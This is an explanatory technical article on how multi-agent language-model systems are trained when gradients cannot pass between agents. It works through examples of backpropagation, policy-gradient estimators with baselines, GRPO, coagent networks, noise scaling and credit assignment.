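# Training and analysing multi-agent AI systems that are not end-to-end differentiable

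## What does it mean that a system of agents is not end-to-end differentiable?

A multi-agent AI system carries out a task using several agents that pass messages to one another. An agent is any component that reads an input and chooses a message or an action, using either a trained model or a script. A system for writing software might have one agent that divides up the job, several that write the code, a script that runs the tests and a final agent that merges the pieces. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) describes several multi-agent products: OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which run coding agents in parallel, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which the company says coordinates up to 300 agents over 4,000 steps. Many researchers use the term *compound AI systems* instead. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*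 (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) defines these as language models, other components such as search tools, and the design that connects them.

Training such a system is harder than training a single neural network. A network learns through backpropagation, which needs a usable derivative at every step between the network's adjustable numbers and its final result. Text messages, tool calls and scripted decisions do not provide these derivatives. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) roughly estimates that optimisation without derivatives can handle fewer than about ten adjustable numbers, while optimisation with derivatives works for billions.

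### Backpropagation through two layers

The adjustable numbers in a network are its parameters, or weights. A loss is a single number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, and training changes the parameters to reduce it. The derivative of the loss with respect to a parameter is the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter changes slightly. These derivatives together form the gradient. Gradient descent repeatedly changes each parameter by a small step opposite in sign to its derivative.

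Take a very small two-layer network. The first layer multiplies the input *x* by a weight *w*₁ and replaces any negative result with zero, which gives an intermediate value *h*. The second multiplies *h* by a weight *w*₂ to give the output *o*. The loss is (*o* − *y*)², where *y* is the correct answer. With *x* = 2, *w*₁ = 0.5, *w*₂ = 3 and *y* = 5, the forward computation gives *h* = 1, *o* = 3 and a loss of 4.

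The chain rule of calculus makes the derivative of a sequence of steps equal to the product of the derivatives of the single steps. Backpropagation applies it from the loss backwards:

- The loss changes with the output at the rate 2(*o* − *y*) = −4.
- The output changes with *w*₂ at the rate *h* = 1, so the derivative for *w*₂ is −4 × 1 = −4.
- The output changes with *h* at the rate *w*₂ = 3, so the derivative for *h* is −4 × 3 = −12.
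- The intermediate value changes with *w*₁ at the rate *x* = 2, so the derivative for *w*₁ is −12 × 2 = −24.

A direct check agrees. Raising *w*₁ from 0.5 to 0.51 lowers the loss from 4 to about 3.76, a drop of 0.24.

The first layer's derivatives depend on the later layers only through the derivative with respect to *h*, which is −12. In the general algorithm that Blondel and Roulet set out, each layer receives the derivative of the loss with respect to its output. It uses this to compute the derivatives for its parameters and its input, then passes the input derivative to the layer below. For a network of any depth, the whole procedure takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network forwards, plus the memory to store every intermediate value.

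A system is end-to-end differentiable when backpropagation reaches through every component back to every parameter. A system can have many components and still meet this condition. Engineers train mixture-of-experts models, which route each input to specialised sub-networks, by ordinary backpropagation because all the parts are differentiable (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026, *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*). The condition concerns what passes between the parts. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) state in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* that backpropagation suffices only when the loss is a deterministic, differentiable function of the parameters.

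### Where the gradient stops

In a system of agents, the agents take the place of the layers. Suppose that two of them are language models, a planner that reads a problem and writes a hint, and a solver that reads the hint and writes an answer. A script then marks the answer right or wrong. To adjust the planner as it adjusts *w*₁, backpropagation would need the derivative of the result with respect to the hint, the counterpart of −12. But the hint is text, and no string lies 0.01 away from "try induction", so that derivative is undefined.

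The chain of useful derivatives breaks where the planner's language model picks a token, which is a word or piece of a word. For each position in the text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with a smooth function. These steps all have derivatives. The program then has to pick one token. If it picks the one with the highest score, a slight change in the scores nearly always leaves the same token on top, so the derivative is zero. Blondel and Roulet call such derivatives well-defined but uninformative. In practice, the software returns zeros without reporting an error, and the planner's weights don't change. If the program instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, Schulman and colleagues describe the path from parameter to loss as "blocked" by the draw. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation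 Graphs* (2019) defines the gradient of a sampling operation as zero. *Learning to Communicate* (2026) adds that converting a model's internal state into tokens can also lose information, which is one motive for letting models exchange internal states directly.

Scripts and routers break the path in a similar way. A router sends easy queries to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, usually by comparing an estimate of difficulty with a threshold. Moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 switches a query rated 0.505 from the expensive model to the cheap one, but most queries are unaffected. Blondel and Roulet analyse if-else statements and find that derivatives pass through whichever branch the program takes, but the derivative with respect to the condition that selects the branch is zero. An engineer could therefore use derivatives to tune the expensive model on the queries that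 reach it, but those derivatives would not show whether the queries should have gone there.

Tools such as search engines and code interpreters take text in and give text out, so gradients cannot pass through them either. They also violate the normal requirement in differentiable programming that a program return the same output for the same input and have no side effects. Search results change from day to day, and a tool that writes to a file changes what the next call will find.

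Developers may also be unable to compute a model's derivatives because they lack access to its weights. Gravara and colleagues compared eight models, running the Gemma and Llama models on their own graphics card and calling the GPT and Claude models through their makers' interfaces. All eight are differentiable neural networks. An engineer can compute the derivatives for Gemma and Llama, but not for GPT and Claude, because the companies keep the weights and customers can only send and receive text.

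Separate ownership can prevent backpropagation between agents even where access is technically possible. Zhang reports that Kimi K2.6 includes a research preview of coordination across vendors, and Chen and colleagues survey the protocols through which separately built components interact, including the Model Context Protocol and Agent-to-Agent. To backpropagate between two companies' systems, one company would have to give derivatives to the other, which would then have to let them change its model. The same difficulty would remain if the agents exchanged smooth numerical signals instead of text.

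The agents themselves are still differentiable. Once the planner has written a message, anyone who holds its weights can compute how the probability of that message would change with each weight, and the same is true of the solver and its answer. The breaks occur where one component passes its output to the next. Even a language model that works alone has a break between its answer and its score, because the answer is text and the marking script returns right or wrong. A team has further breaks where agents pass messages to each other.

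### A smooth objective made of runs that are not

The missing path does not mean that the question "which way should the planner change?" has no answer. Suppose the planner has only two messages at its disposal. It sends message A with probability *p* = 0.6 and message B otherwise. The solver succeeds 90% of the time after A and 50% of the time after B. The expected success of the pair is

*J*(*p*) = 0.9*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.4*p*,

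which comes to 0.74 at *p* = 0.6. The derivative with respect to *p* is 0.4, the gap between the two success rates. If the planner sent A with probability 0.7, expected success would rise to 0.78. This function is a straight line, as smooth as a function can be, even though a discrete message sits in the middle of the system.

Ordinary backpropagation can compute the rest of the gradient. Suppose the planner computes *p* from an internal score *θ* with the logistic function, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*)), whose derivative is *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.24. The derivative of expected success with respect to *θ* is then 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096, where only the factor 0.4 has to come from outside the planner. The chain rule then gives the derivatives with respect to the planner's weights.

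Differentiating a single run does not give the gradient of the average success rate. Suppose the planner draws a random number between 0 and 1 and sends A when the number is below *p*. If the draw is 0.3, the message is A at both *p* = 0.60 and *p* = 0.61, so nothing downstream changes and the derivative of this run is zero. The message changes only for draws between 0.60 and 0.61. These occur in one run out of a hundred, and in those runs the chance of success jumps from 0.5 to 0.9. Averaged over all runs, the increase is 0.004, which matches a slope of 0.4 over a step of 0.01. The whole gradient comes from these rare, large changes, and differentiating run by run misses them. *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (Arya, Schauer and colleagues, 2022) shows the same thing with a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. The derivative of a single toss is almost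 surely 0, although the derivative of the average toss is 1.

Because the planner samples its message, its probabilities can shift gradually, and expected success shifts with them. If it always sent the higher-scoring message, expected success would be 0.9 when A scored higher and 0.5 when B did, with a jump where the scores are equal and a slope of zero everywhere else.

It is also easy to compute 0.4 when there are two messages and both success rates are known. Blondel and Roulet note that averaging over a program's branches restores the derivative but requires evaluating every branch. A 100-token message from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10 to the power 470 branches, and nobody knows their success rates in advance. Schulman and colleagues showed that the gradient of the expected loss can exist even if whatever lies behind the sampled choice is not differentiable, or even known. Methods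 that estimate gradients from samples can therefore still estimate the planner's gradient when the solver is a closed commercial model or a script.

### Systems as graphs

Real systems have more parts than a planner and a solver, and the parts in use vary from one task to the next. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, offer a notation that covers them. They describe a system as a directed graph whose nodes are operations, such as a call to a language model, a document search or a tool. Node *i* turns its input *X*ᵢ into an output

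*Y*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ; Θᵢ),

where Θᵢ stands for the node's parameters. Some of these are numerical, for instance a model's weights or its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are. Others are textual, above all the prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before its input.

The edges are conditional. A function *c*ᵢⱼ(*τ*) has the value 1 when the output of node *i* goes to node *j* and 0 when it does not, and it depends on *τ*, the state of the run so far, which includes the query and the intermediate outputs. A node's input is the concatenation of the outputs that reach it over active edges. The query enters at an input node. An output node passes on what it receives as the final answer and has no active outgoing edges, so the run ends there. Loops are allowed. A designer who wants to rule them out can record the visited nodes in *τ* and forbid any return to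 them. The aim is then to choose the system Φ that maximises the average score over *N* training queries,

(1/*N*) Σ *μ*(Φ(*q*ᵢ), *m*ᵢ),

where *μ* scores the answer to query *q*ᵢ with the help of extra information *m*ᵢ, such as the correct solution.

Suppose the planner and solver write programs, and a script tests the solver's program and sends the error message back to the planner if the test fails. In the graph, this feedback is an edge that switches on after a failure, so one task may take two model calls and another eight. The weights inside each model node have derivatives in the limited sense described above. The prompt "give a short hint" has no derivative because it is text, and the rule that switches the edge on has no informative derivative. The formula also maximises over all of Φ, so the wiring can change too. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish methods that adjust only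 the parameters of a fixed graph from methods that also add, remove or reconnect nodes.

### Policies, rollouts, traces and rewards

Most methods for training these systems come from reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards, and use its vocabulary. An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an output given an input, usually a probability distribution over outputs. In the example, the planner's policy assigns probability 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. A script is also a policy, usually one that puts all its probability on a single output.

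A *rollout* is one complete run of the system on one task, and a *trace* is the record of its messages, tool calls and routing decisions. Zhang treats the trace as a graph of events whose edges show which events depended on which others. A graph is needed rather than a plain sequence because agents work in parallel and some exist only if another agent starts them. Two rollouts of the same task can therefore produce traces with different structures. A trace serves much the same purpose as the intermediate values that backpropagation stores during the forward pass, except that no derivatives link its entries.

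A *shared reward* is a single score for the final result, given in full to every agent. Training increases this reward instead of decreasing a loss. The planner and solver both receive 1 if the solver's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the expected reward is the 0.74 computed above. *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* (2026) describes this even distribution as a common strategy, and adds that the agents' dependence on one another makes it hard to tell what each contributed.

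### Three separate tasks

When a team of agents performs badly, people can easily blame the missing gradient for too much, so it helps to distinguish three tasks that they often discuss together.

*Estimating the gradient* means recovering its value, 0.4, from rollouts. This is necessary because gradients can't be backpropagated through the messages. The estimate can be correct on average even if every agent receives the same reward.

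*Dividing credit* means working out what each agent contributed to a particular result. Suppose the planner sends B and the solver succeeds anyway. Both receive a reward of 1, although the planner chose the worse message and the solver made up for it. Any team that shares a score faces this problem, including a team of people. *GBC* (2026) criticises existing ways of optimising multi-agent systems because they rely on coarse signals that do not attribute the outcome to particular agents and steps.

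*Explaining behaviour* means finding out why the solver fails half the time after message B. Perhaps B leaves out a unit of measurement, or the solver misreads an abbreviation. The slope of 0.4 doesn't reveal either cause, and an exact division of credit would show only that B was a poor choice. Gravara and colleagues observe that when a compound system's accuracy drops, the fault may lie in any upstream component, and there is no gradient to trace it. A gradient would narrow the search because it measures how sensitive the result is to each part. But even in a single large network, engineers can compute every derivative without being able to explain why the network gave a particular answer.

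## How can agents learn when no gradient passes between them?

Backpropagation can supply every part of the planner's gradient except the factor of 0.4, which is the gap between the success rates after messages A and B. Engineers can estimate that gap by running the system many times and comparing the rewards that follow different messages. The most common method is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE or policy gradient. Its estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average, but a single estimate can be far from the true value. The error grows with the number of agents that learn from the same reward.

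### From rollouts to a gradient

Let *π*(*m*) be the probability that the planner sends message *m*, and let *R* be the reward at the end of the rollout. The expected reward is a sum over all possible messages,

*J* = Σ *π*(*m*) E[*R* | *m*],

where E[*R* | *m*] is the average reward when the planner sends *m*. The planner's parameter *θ* affects only *π*(*m*). For a given message, it has no further influence on the solver or on the marking script. The derivative is therefore

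∂*J*/∂*θ* = Σ (∂*π*(*m*)/∂*θ*) E[*R* | *m*].

This sum has far too many terms to evaluate one by one, but the derivative of a logarithm offers a way round the problem. Since ∂log *π*(*m*)/∂*θ* is the derivative of *π*(*m*) divided by *π*(*m*) itself, the sum equals

Σ *π*(*m*) (∂log *π*(*m*)/∂*θ*) E[*R* | *m*] = E[*R* · ∂log *π*(*m*)/∂*θ*].

The right-hand side is an average over messages drawn from the planner's policy, and each rollout draws one. Multiplying a rollout's reward by ∂log *π*(*m*)/∂*θ*, which statisticians call the score, gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

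In the example, the score is 1 − *p* = 0.4 for message A and −*p* = −0.6 for message B. A successful rollout gives an estimate of 0.4 if the message was A and −0.6 if it was B, and a failed rollout gives 0. Successes after A make up 54% of rollouts and successes after B make up 20%, so the average estimate is 0.54 × 0.4 − 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.096. The chain rule gave the same value but required both success rates, while the estimator uses only messages and rewards.

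When the planner is a language model, the log-probability of a message is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Backpropagation inside the model gives the derivative of that sum, and the reward multiplies the result.

### Baselines and advantages

The single estimates of 0.4, −0.6 and 0 are far from the true gradient of 0.096. Their standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is about 0.39, or four times the gradient. Every success makes the message sent more likely, even if it was the worse one, and failures have no effect.

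Subtracting a baseline *b* from the reward reduces this noise. The estimate becomes (*R* − *b*) · ∂log *π*(*m*)/∂*θ*, and its average stays the same because the subtracted part averages to zero:

E[*b* · ∂log *π*(*m*)/∂*θ*] = *b* Σ ∂*π*(*m*)/∂*θ* = *b* · ∂(Σ *π*(*m*))/∂*θ* = *b* · ∂1/∂*θ* = 0.

The probabilities of all messages add up to 1, so their sum cannot change with *θ*. The argument holds for any baseline *b* that does not depend on the message drawn. The baseline may depend on what the agent read beforehand, so a hard problem can have a lower baseline than an easy one.

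With the average reward of 0.74 as the baseline, a failure after B now counts against B, and the standard deviation falls from 0.39 to 0.21. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the gradient takes about 500 rollouts instead of 1,600. *Structural Credit Assignment with Coordinated Exploration* (Chung, 2022) explains that the gradient measures the covariance between the reward and what an agent does, and that a covariance estimate is less noisy when both quantities have their averages subtracted than when only one does.

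The difference *R* − *b* estimates the advantage, which is how much better an output did than was to be expected in that situation. One way to find a baseline is to train a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, avoids the second network by running the same task several times. For *G* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

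*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G),

where std is the standard deviation. If three rollouts out of four succeed, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 0.58 and the failure one of −1.73. Training multiplies the derivative of each token's log-probability by the advantage of the rollout that contains it. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy.

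If all four rollouts succeed or all four fail, the formula divides zero by zero. *Co-RL* (2026), which analyses language models that learn from one another's answers, sets the update to zero in these cases. Tasks that a system always or never solves therefore use computation without training the system.

GRPO differs from the exact gradient in two ways. It includes each rollout's own reward in the mean, which shrinks the expected update by a factor of 1 − 1/*G* but does not change its direction. It also divides by the standard deviation, which has a larger effect because it changes how much each task counts. The standard deviation is 0.5 for a task with a 50% success rate and about 0.22 for one with a 95% success rate, so the division more than doubles the easier task's weight relative to the harder one. In a system of agents, the simplest version gives *A*ᵢ to every message in rollout *i*,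 which can make joint training unstable.

### Why every agent can use the same rule

So far only the planner has been learning. If the solver learns too, each agent's reward depends on another agent that keeps changing, and it is not obvious that separate updates will improve the pair. The coagent policy gradient theorem settles this. A coagent network consists of agents that each make random choices, pass them on and learn from the same reward. Kostas, Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Asynchronous Coagent Networks*, define the local policy gradient of agent *i* as

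Δᵢ = E[Σₜ *γ*ᵗ *G*ₜ ∂ln *π*ᵢ(*X*ₜ, *U*ₜ, *θ*ᵢ)/∂*θ*ᵢ].

Here *X*ₜ is what the agent reads at step *t*, *U*ₜ is what it sends, and *G*ₜ is the total of the rewards from then on. The factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. For a single reward at the end and *γ* = 1, this is the score-function estimator added up over all the agent's messages. The theorem is that the gradient of the whole network consists of these local gradients side by side:

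∇*J* = (Δ₁, Δ₂, …, Δₘ).

Each agent treats the others as part of its environment. If all parameters stay fixed during the rollouts, and every agent then takes a step along an unbiased estimate of its own local gradient, the network as a whole follows an unbiased estimate of the true gradient.

With a planner and a solver, the probability of a whole trace is the probability of the planner's hint given the problem, times the probability of the solver's answer given the hint. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, with each agent's weights in only one term. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to one agent's weights therefore depends only on that agent's term, so no gradient has to pass between the agents.

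Thomas and Barto stated the theorem in 2011, but Kostas and colleagues found the 2011 proof incomplete. It covered only two agents and did not show that the environment in the proof was the one an agent in the network faces. The 2020 paper closes both gaps and extends the result to networks with loops and to agents that act at different rates. This extension matters for the planner and solver that write programs, because work can go back several times when tests fail.

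The same calculation shows why scripts and tools need only be runnable. A search engine adds a term to the logarithm, the probability that it returns certain results for a certain query. The term contains no trainable weights, so it vanishes from every agent's derivative, and no one needs to know its value. *Hindsight Network Credit Assignment* (Young, 2020) gives the proof for a single unit using only two facts: the unit's parameters do not affect the probability of its inputs, and once its input and output are known, they do not affect the expected reward. Anything downstream of the unit affects the estimate only through the reward.

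A component needs to make random choices in order to learn. With a fixed threshold, a router always sends the same query to the same model, so we never learn from rollouts how the other model would have handled it. If the router picks the expensive model with a probability that rises smoothly with the rating, it has a score (the gradient of the log-probability of its choice) like any other agent, and both models can remain closed.

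*Coagent Networks* (Kostas, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem to agents that share parameters and act at different times. This covers a common setup where one language model acts as both planner and solver under different prompts. Training computes each role's local gradient and adds them together. The paper also points out that a coagent can be a deep network, in which case the local rule supplies the gradient at the network's output and backpropagation computes the gradients for its inner layers.

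The theorem concerns the direction of the average update, and agents that follow a gradient can still settle on a poor solution. Suppose the two agents have settled on a clumsy notation for hints. If only one of them switches to a better notation, success falls, so each agent's local gradient keeps it using the clumsy one. Backpropagation through the whole system would get stuck at the same point.

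### How the noise grows with the number of agents

Learning without the missing derivatives makes gradient estimates noisy, and the noise can be calculated exactly in a small example. Suppose *N* agents each send one bit, 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the shared reward is the sum of the bits. The best policy is to send 1 every time. Each agent computes its probability of sending 1 from a parameter *θ*ᵢ with the logistic function, so the true gradient for every agent is ½ × ½ = 1/4.

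The average reward is *N*/2. With this as the baseline, agent *i*'s estimate is (*R* − *N*/2)(*b*ᵢ − ½), where *b*ᵢ is its bit. Let *s*ⱼ stand for *b*ⱼ − ½, which is either +½ or −½. Then *R* − *N*/2 is the sum of all the *s*ⱼ, and the estimate becomes

*s*ᵢ² + *s*ᵢ Σ_{j≠i} *s*ⱼ = 1/4 + *s*ᵢ Σ_{j≠i} *s*ⱼ.

The 1/4 is the exact gradient. The remainder comes entirely from the other agents' bits and has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(*N* − 1)/4.

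With the average reward as a baseline, a single agent gets the exact gradient from one rollout. With two agents the noise is as large as the signal, and with 101 agents it is ten times as large. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the gradient takes 100 rollouts for two agents and 10,000 for 101. Without the baseline, the noise at 101 agents would be about 101 times the signal, so the baseline helps, but much of the problem remains. A baseline specific to agent *i* could also subtract the other agents' bits, which is a way of dividing credit among the agents.

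*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) gives the same pattern in a general form. The variance of an agent's estimate, which is the square of its standard deviation, is roughly *σ*²_self + (*N* − 1)*σ*²_others, so the number of rollouts must grow with *N* to keep the error constant. The paper's remedy is to reintroduce derivatives, using the differentiable models of an efficient system state that engineers have for cloud scheduling and power distribution. The distance from that state gives each agent a direction to move in. With this signal, training converged within ten episodes on average for up to 1,500 agents. No comparable formula describes a good exchange of text between a planner and a solver.

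Adding up bits is an easy case because every bit always affects the reward. In Chung's example, the 99 people of a town elect a mayor by majority, each voting by coin toss. One person's vote decides the result only when the other 98 split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time. In every other election, the voter learns from an outcome their vote did not affect.

Training a team of language models can be noisier than the number of agents suggests. A 100-token message is a sequence of 100 random draws that all receive the same advantage, so even a single model has this problem to some extent.

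### Comparisons with backpropagation

To measure how much learning suffers without gradients between agents, researchers used ordinary neural networks, where backpropagation provides a baseline. They made each node an agent with random outputs and trained it by reinforcement learning. Williams had proposed REINFORCE for such networks in 1992. The main comparisons date from 2020 to 2023 and used small networks.

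Gupta, Mihucz and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Credit Assignment in Neural Networks using Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 64 nodes to classify MNIST handwritten digits and predict Boston house prices. Each node drew its output from a normal distribution whose mean it learned. Where possible, the team used the same architecture and optimiser as in the comparison network trained by backpropagation. They tuned the settings of both networks, averaged results over ten runs and switched off the randomness for testing.

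Backpropagation clearly did better on both datasets. Three kinds of baseline, including one that a separate learner fitted for each layer, did not close the gap. Averaging the gradient estimates from 50 runs of the random network on each example let it learn almost as fast as under backpropagation. The gap was therefore due to noise in the estimates, not to a worse solution at the end of training. For a team of agents, the equivalent remedy is to run many more rollouts.

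The experiments also varied how much of the network counted as one agent. When the whole network was a single agent with backpropagation inside, it performed about as well as the ordinary network. Performance dropped sharply when random agents took over the intermediate layers. This favours a few large agents over many small ones, which is how teams of language models are already built.

A three-layer network whose nodes could send only 0 or 1 matched the accuracy of backpropagation, above 99% on the training data, but it needed about 10,000 passes through the data, compared with 50 in the standard MNIST comparison. The agents did better than backpropagation only when they learned from a stream of examples in which each closely resembled the one before. At the highest level of correlation between successive examples, backpropagation failed to learn while the agents improved steadily. Backpropagation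 did better on independent examples.

Other work tried to give each unit a more informative signal than the shared reward. *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, 2022) uses Weight Maximization, which rewards a hidden unit when its connections to later units grow stronger, on the reasoning that later units give large weights to useful inputs. Chung tested networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 binary units on four tasks. In the multiplexer task, the network must output the one input bit that other input bits point to. The other three are standard control problems: balancing a pole, swinging up a jointed arm and landing a spacecraft. The results are rewards averaged over the whole of training and over ten runs, so faster learning raises them, and higher is better on every task.

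| Task | REINFORCE in every unit | Weight Maximization | Straight-through estimator | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplexer | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| CartPole | 164 | 390 | 421 | 412 |
| Acrobot | −134 | −97 | −99 | −92 |
| LunarLander | −94 | 111 | 48 | 72 |

The network trained with backpropagation had an advantage because its units were continuous and could pass on more information. When Chung varied the size of the network on the multiplexer task, backpropagation and Weight Maximization both improved with more units. REINFORCE did best with hidden layers of only 16 and 8 units and did worse with larger ones, which is consistent with the *N*-bit example.

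MAP propagation (Chung, 2020, *MAP Propagation Algorithm*) keeps the shared reward but, before each update, shifts the hidden units' recorded values towards those most probable given the network's input and final action. In the election example, all 99 people would remember voting for the winner. The method scored 460 on CartPole, against 47 for REINFORCE and 459 for backpropagation, and beat both on LunarLander. Its estimates are biased, and the 20 adjustment steps used in these experiments required about 20 times as many layer updates as backpropagation.

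Both methods rely on numerical connections between units. When a planner sends a solver a hint in English, there is no connection weight between them to increase. MAP propagation would have to search for a more probable hint, because it could not adjust the existing one slightly. Young's own method may be easier to adapt. It credits a unit's output by how much it raised the probability of the next units' responses, which provably reduces the noise in the estimated value of each output without adding bias. It beat REINFORCE on MNIST when the networks received only a right-or-wrong reward. Using it to train a planner would require the solver's probability of giving the same answer after other hints, which an engineer can compute if the solver is an open model.

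The largest test used a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant task in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Kostas, Jordan and colleagues controlled it with 40 agents, 32 of which sent binary signals to the eight that chose the joint movements. The network reached an average return of 4,187 over 100 runs, well above the 2,600 or so at which the robot walks reasonably. A conventional network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 5,742. PPO reuses its data and includes many refinements that the coagent algorithm lacked, so the difference in returns does not show how much backpropagation helped. The coagent system also used backpropagation to train its critic.

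More recent work has looked for rules that scale better. *Noise-based reward-modulated learning* (2025) tested a noise-based rule on CartPole and Acrobot and found that it could assign credit in networks with two and three hidden layers, where an older reward-based rule struggled. In *Unipolar Neuron Networks Trained by Recirculation for Reward-Based Continual Learning*, Leon (2026) trains a network by sending requested changes back through the same connections that carried the signals forward, a method that closely follows the gradient. With two added mechanisms against forgetting, the network stayed accurate over a series of tasks, whereas gradient-based training of the same network almost completely erased what it had learned on earlier tasks.

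*Is Backpropagation Optimal?* (Zhang, Tang and Koyejo, 2026) questions whether backpropagation should be the standard for judging other methods. It studies synthetic gradients, where part of a network predicts the gradient from local information. If the feedback is noisy and the local information is sufficient, a good prediction has a smaller error than the backpropagated gradient, because it averages out noise that backpropagation passes on in full. Without this uncertainty in the feedback, backpropagation is the best unbiased choice. The theory assumes that every part is differentiable, so it does not apply directly to agents that exchange text.

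### Replacing the discrete choice with a smooth one

Instead of estimating the missing derivative from rewards, an engineer can change the message so that a derivative exists. The Gumbel-softmax method starts from an exact way of drawing a token. It adds a random number *g*ₖ, from what is known as the Gumbel distribution, to the model's score *s*ₖ for each token *k*, and picks the token with the highest total. To make this smooth, the method replaces the pick with weights

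*y*ₖ = exp((*s*ₖ + *g*ₖ)/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp((*s*ⱼ + *g*ⱼ)/*τ*).

The solver then reads a weighted mixture of tokens, perhaps 60% "triangle" and 40% "circle", and backpropagation can pass through the mixture to the planner. The temperature *τ* controls how mixed the message is. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one token, but the derivatives become erratic. Raising the temperature steadies them, but the solver then trains on blends it will never receive in use. The resulting gradient is biased, so averaging over more rollouts will not bring it to the true value.

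With the straight-through estimator, an agent sends a discrete token on the forward pass, and the backward pass computes derivatives as if the choice had been smooth. The resulting gradient can have the wrong sign. Suppose an agent sends 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, and the reward is (*b* − 0.45)², where *b* is the bit. The reward is 0.3025 for a 1 and 0.2025 for a 0, so the true derivative of the expected reward with respect to the probability is 0.1. The straight-through estimator averages the slope 2(*b* − 0.45) over the two bits and gets −0.1, so training would make the agent send the better message less often.

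How much the bias matters depends on the task. The straight-through estimator did far better than REINFORCE in Chung's experiments, but Gupta and colleagues found the opposite on MNIST with binary nodes. Young cites a compromise by Tucker and colleagues (2017) that uses a smooth relaxation only to build a baseline for REINFORCE, which reduces noise while keeping the estimate unbiased.

For agents that exchange text, access is often the harder constraint. Both methods need the derivative of the reward with respect to the solver's input, so an engineer must have the solver's weights and a differentiable way of scoring its answer. Neither method works with a closed model, a search engine or a pass-or-fail test unless another estimator supplies the missing derivative.

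### Changing the parameters and rerunning the system

Evolution strategies need no derivatives at all, even inside the agents. They add random changes to the parameters, run the whole system with each changed version and move towards the changes that earned higher rewards. With *n* random vectors *ε*ᵢ, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a step size *σ*, a basic estimate of the gradient is

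(1/(*nσ*)) Σ *R*(*θ* + *σε*ᵢ) *ε*ᵢ.

Strictly, this is the gradient of the reward averaged over small random changes to *θ*. The averaging smooths out jumps in the reward, so the method works for scripts and for agents that never choose at random. It could tune the router's threshold directly. If the system solves 78% of a large set of queries with the threshold at 0.55 and 74% with it at 0.45, the estimated slope is 0.04/0.10 = 0.4.

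With many parameters, the comparison becomes much less informative, because each run yields only one number for all the parameters that changed. If the reward varies linearly with *d* parameters and nothing else is random, comparing each change with the unchanged system over *n* runs gives an estimate whose typical error is √((*d* + 1)/*n*) times the size of the gradient. Reducing the error to a tenth of the gradient's size takes 400 runs for three parameters and about 100 billion runs for a billion parameters. Rougher estimates can still be useful, since errors in directions that hardly affect the reward do little harm.

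The score-function estimator avoids this dependence on the number of weights because it varies what the agents send, and backpropagation then computes how each weight affected the probability of sending it. Gupta and colleagues report that earlier research on neural networks similarly favoured varying the outputs of nodes over varying their weights. Evolution strategies suit systems with no weights to train and a few numerical settings, such as a router's threshold and the temperatures of two closed models.

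## Why does a shared reward not show what each agent contributed?

In 27% of the planner and solver's successes, the planner had sent the worse message, B, and still received the full reward. Such misleading rewards average out over many rollouts, but the reward for a single rollout does not separate the planner's contribution from the solver's. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (Balduzzi and Ghifary, 2015) lists training an entire network with a single number as a disadvantage of REINFORCE. Dividing the reward more finely requires a counterfactual, meaning what the result would have been if one agent had acted differently.

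### Credit over time and credit across agents

An agent that takes many actions before receiving a reward has to work out which of them mattered. For example, the critical action might come at time 12 and the reward at time 32. This is the problem of assigning credit over time, and it arises even for a single agent, such as a chess player. The problem of assigning credit across agents arises when several agents share one score, even if each acts only once and all act at the same time, as voters do. A pipeline has both problems, because the planner is a different agent from the solver and also acts earlier.

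Removing conflict between agents does not ensure that their policy works well over time. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) studies networks in which each router is an agent that chooses where to send data packets, and the aim is to minimise the total cost of all traffic. Suppose two routers have one packet each. Each can use a shared link, which costs *x*³ in total for *x* packets, or its own private link, which costs 2. A lone packet on the shared link costs only 1, so both routers choose it and the total is 8. Using the two private links would have cost 4. Choosing the best routes for all current traffic together removes this conflict, but it can still be a poor policy over time because today's routes affect the load that later traffic meets.

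The example also shows that splitting a team's result into shares and training each agent on its own share can make the team's result worse. The two routers' costs add up exactly to the total, yet the total rises when each router minimises its own cost.

### Why dividing credit takes a model

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski defines credit assignment as turning feedback into improvements in a strategy, and contrasts learning to act with learning to predict. The observed outcome shows a learner how to correct a wrong prediction, but a learner that acts sees only the reward for what it did. Without knowing what the alternatives would have earned, it can't tell whether a reward of 1 was good or bad. Demski concludes that the learner needs a model to make that comparison. For example, a company's managers can find the cause of falling profits because they know how product quality affects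 sales and which parts of the production line affect quality.

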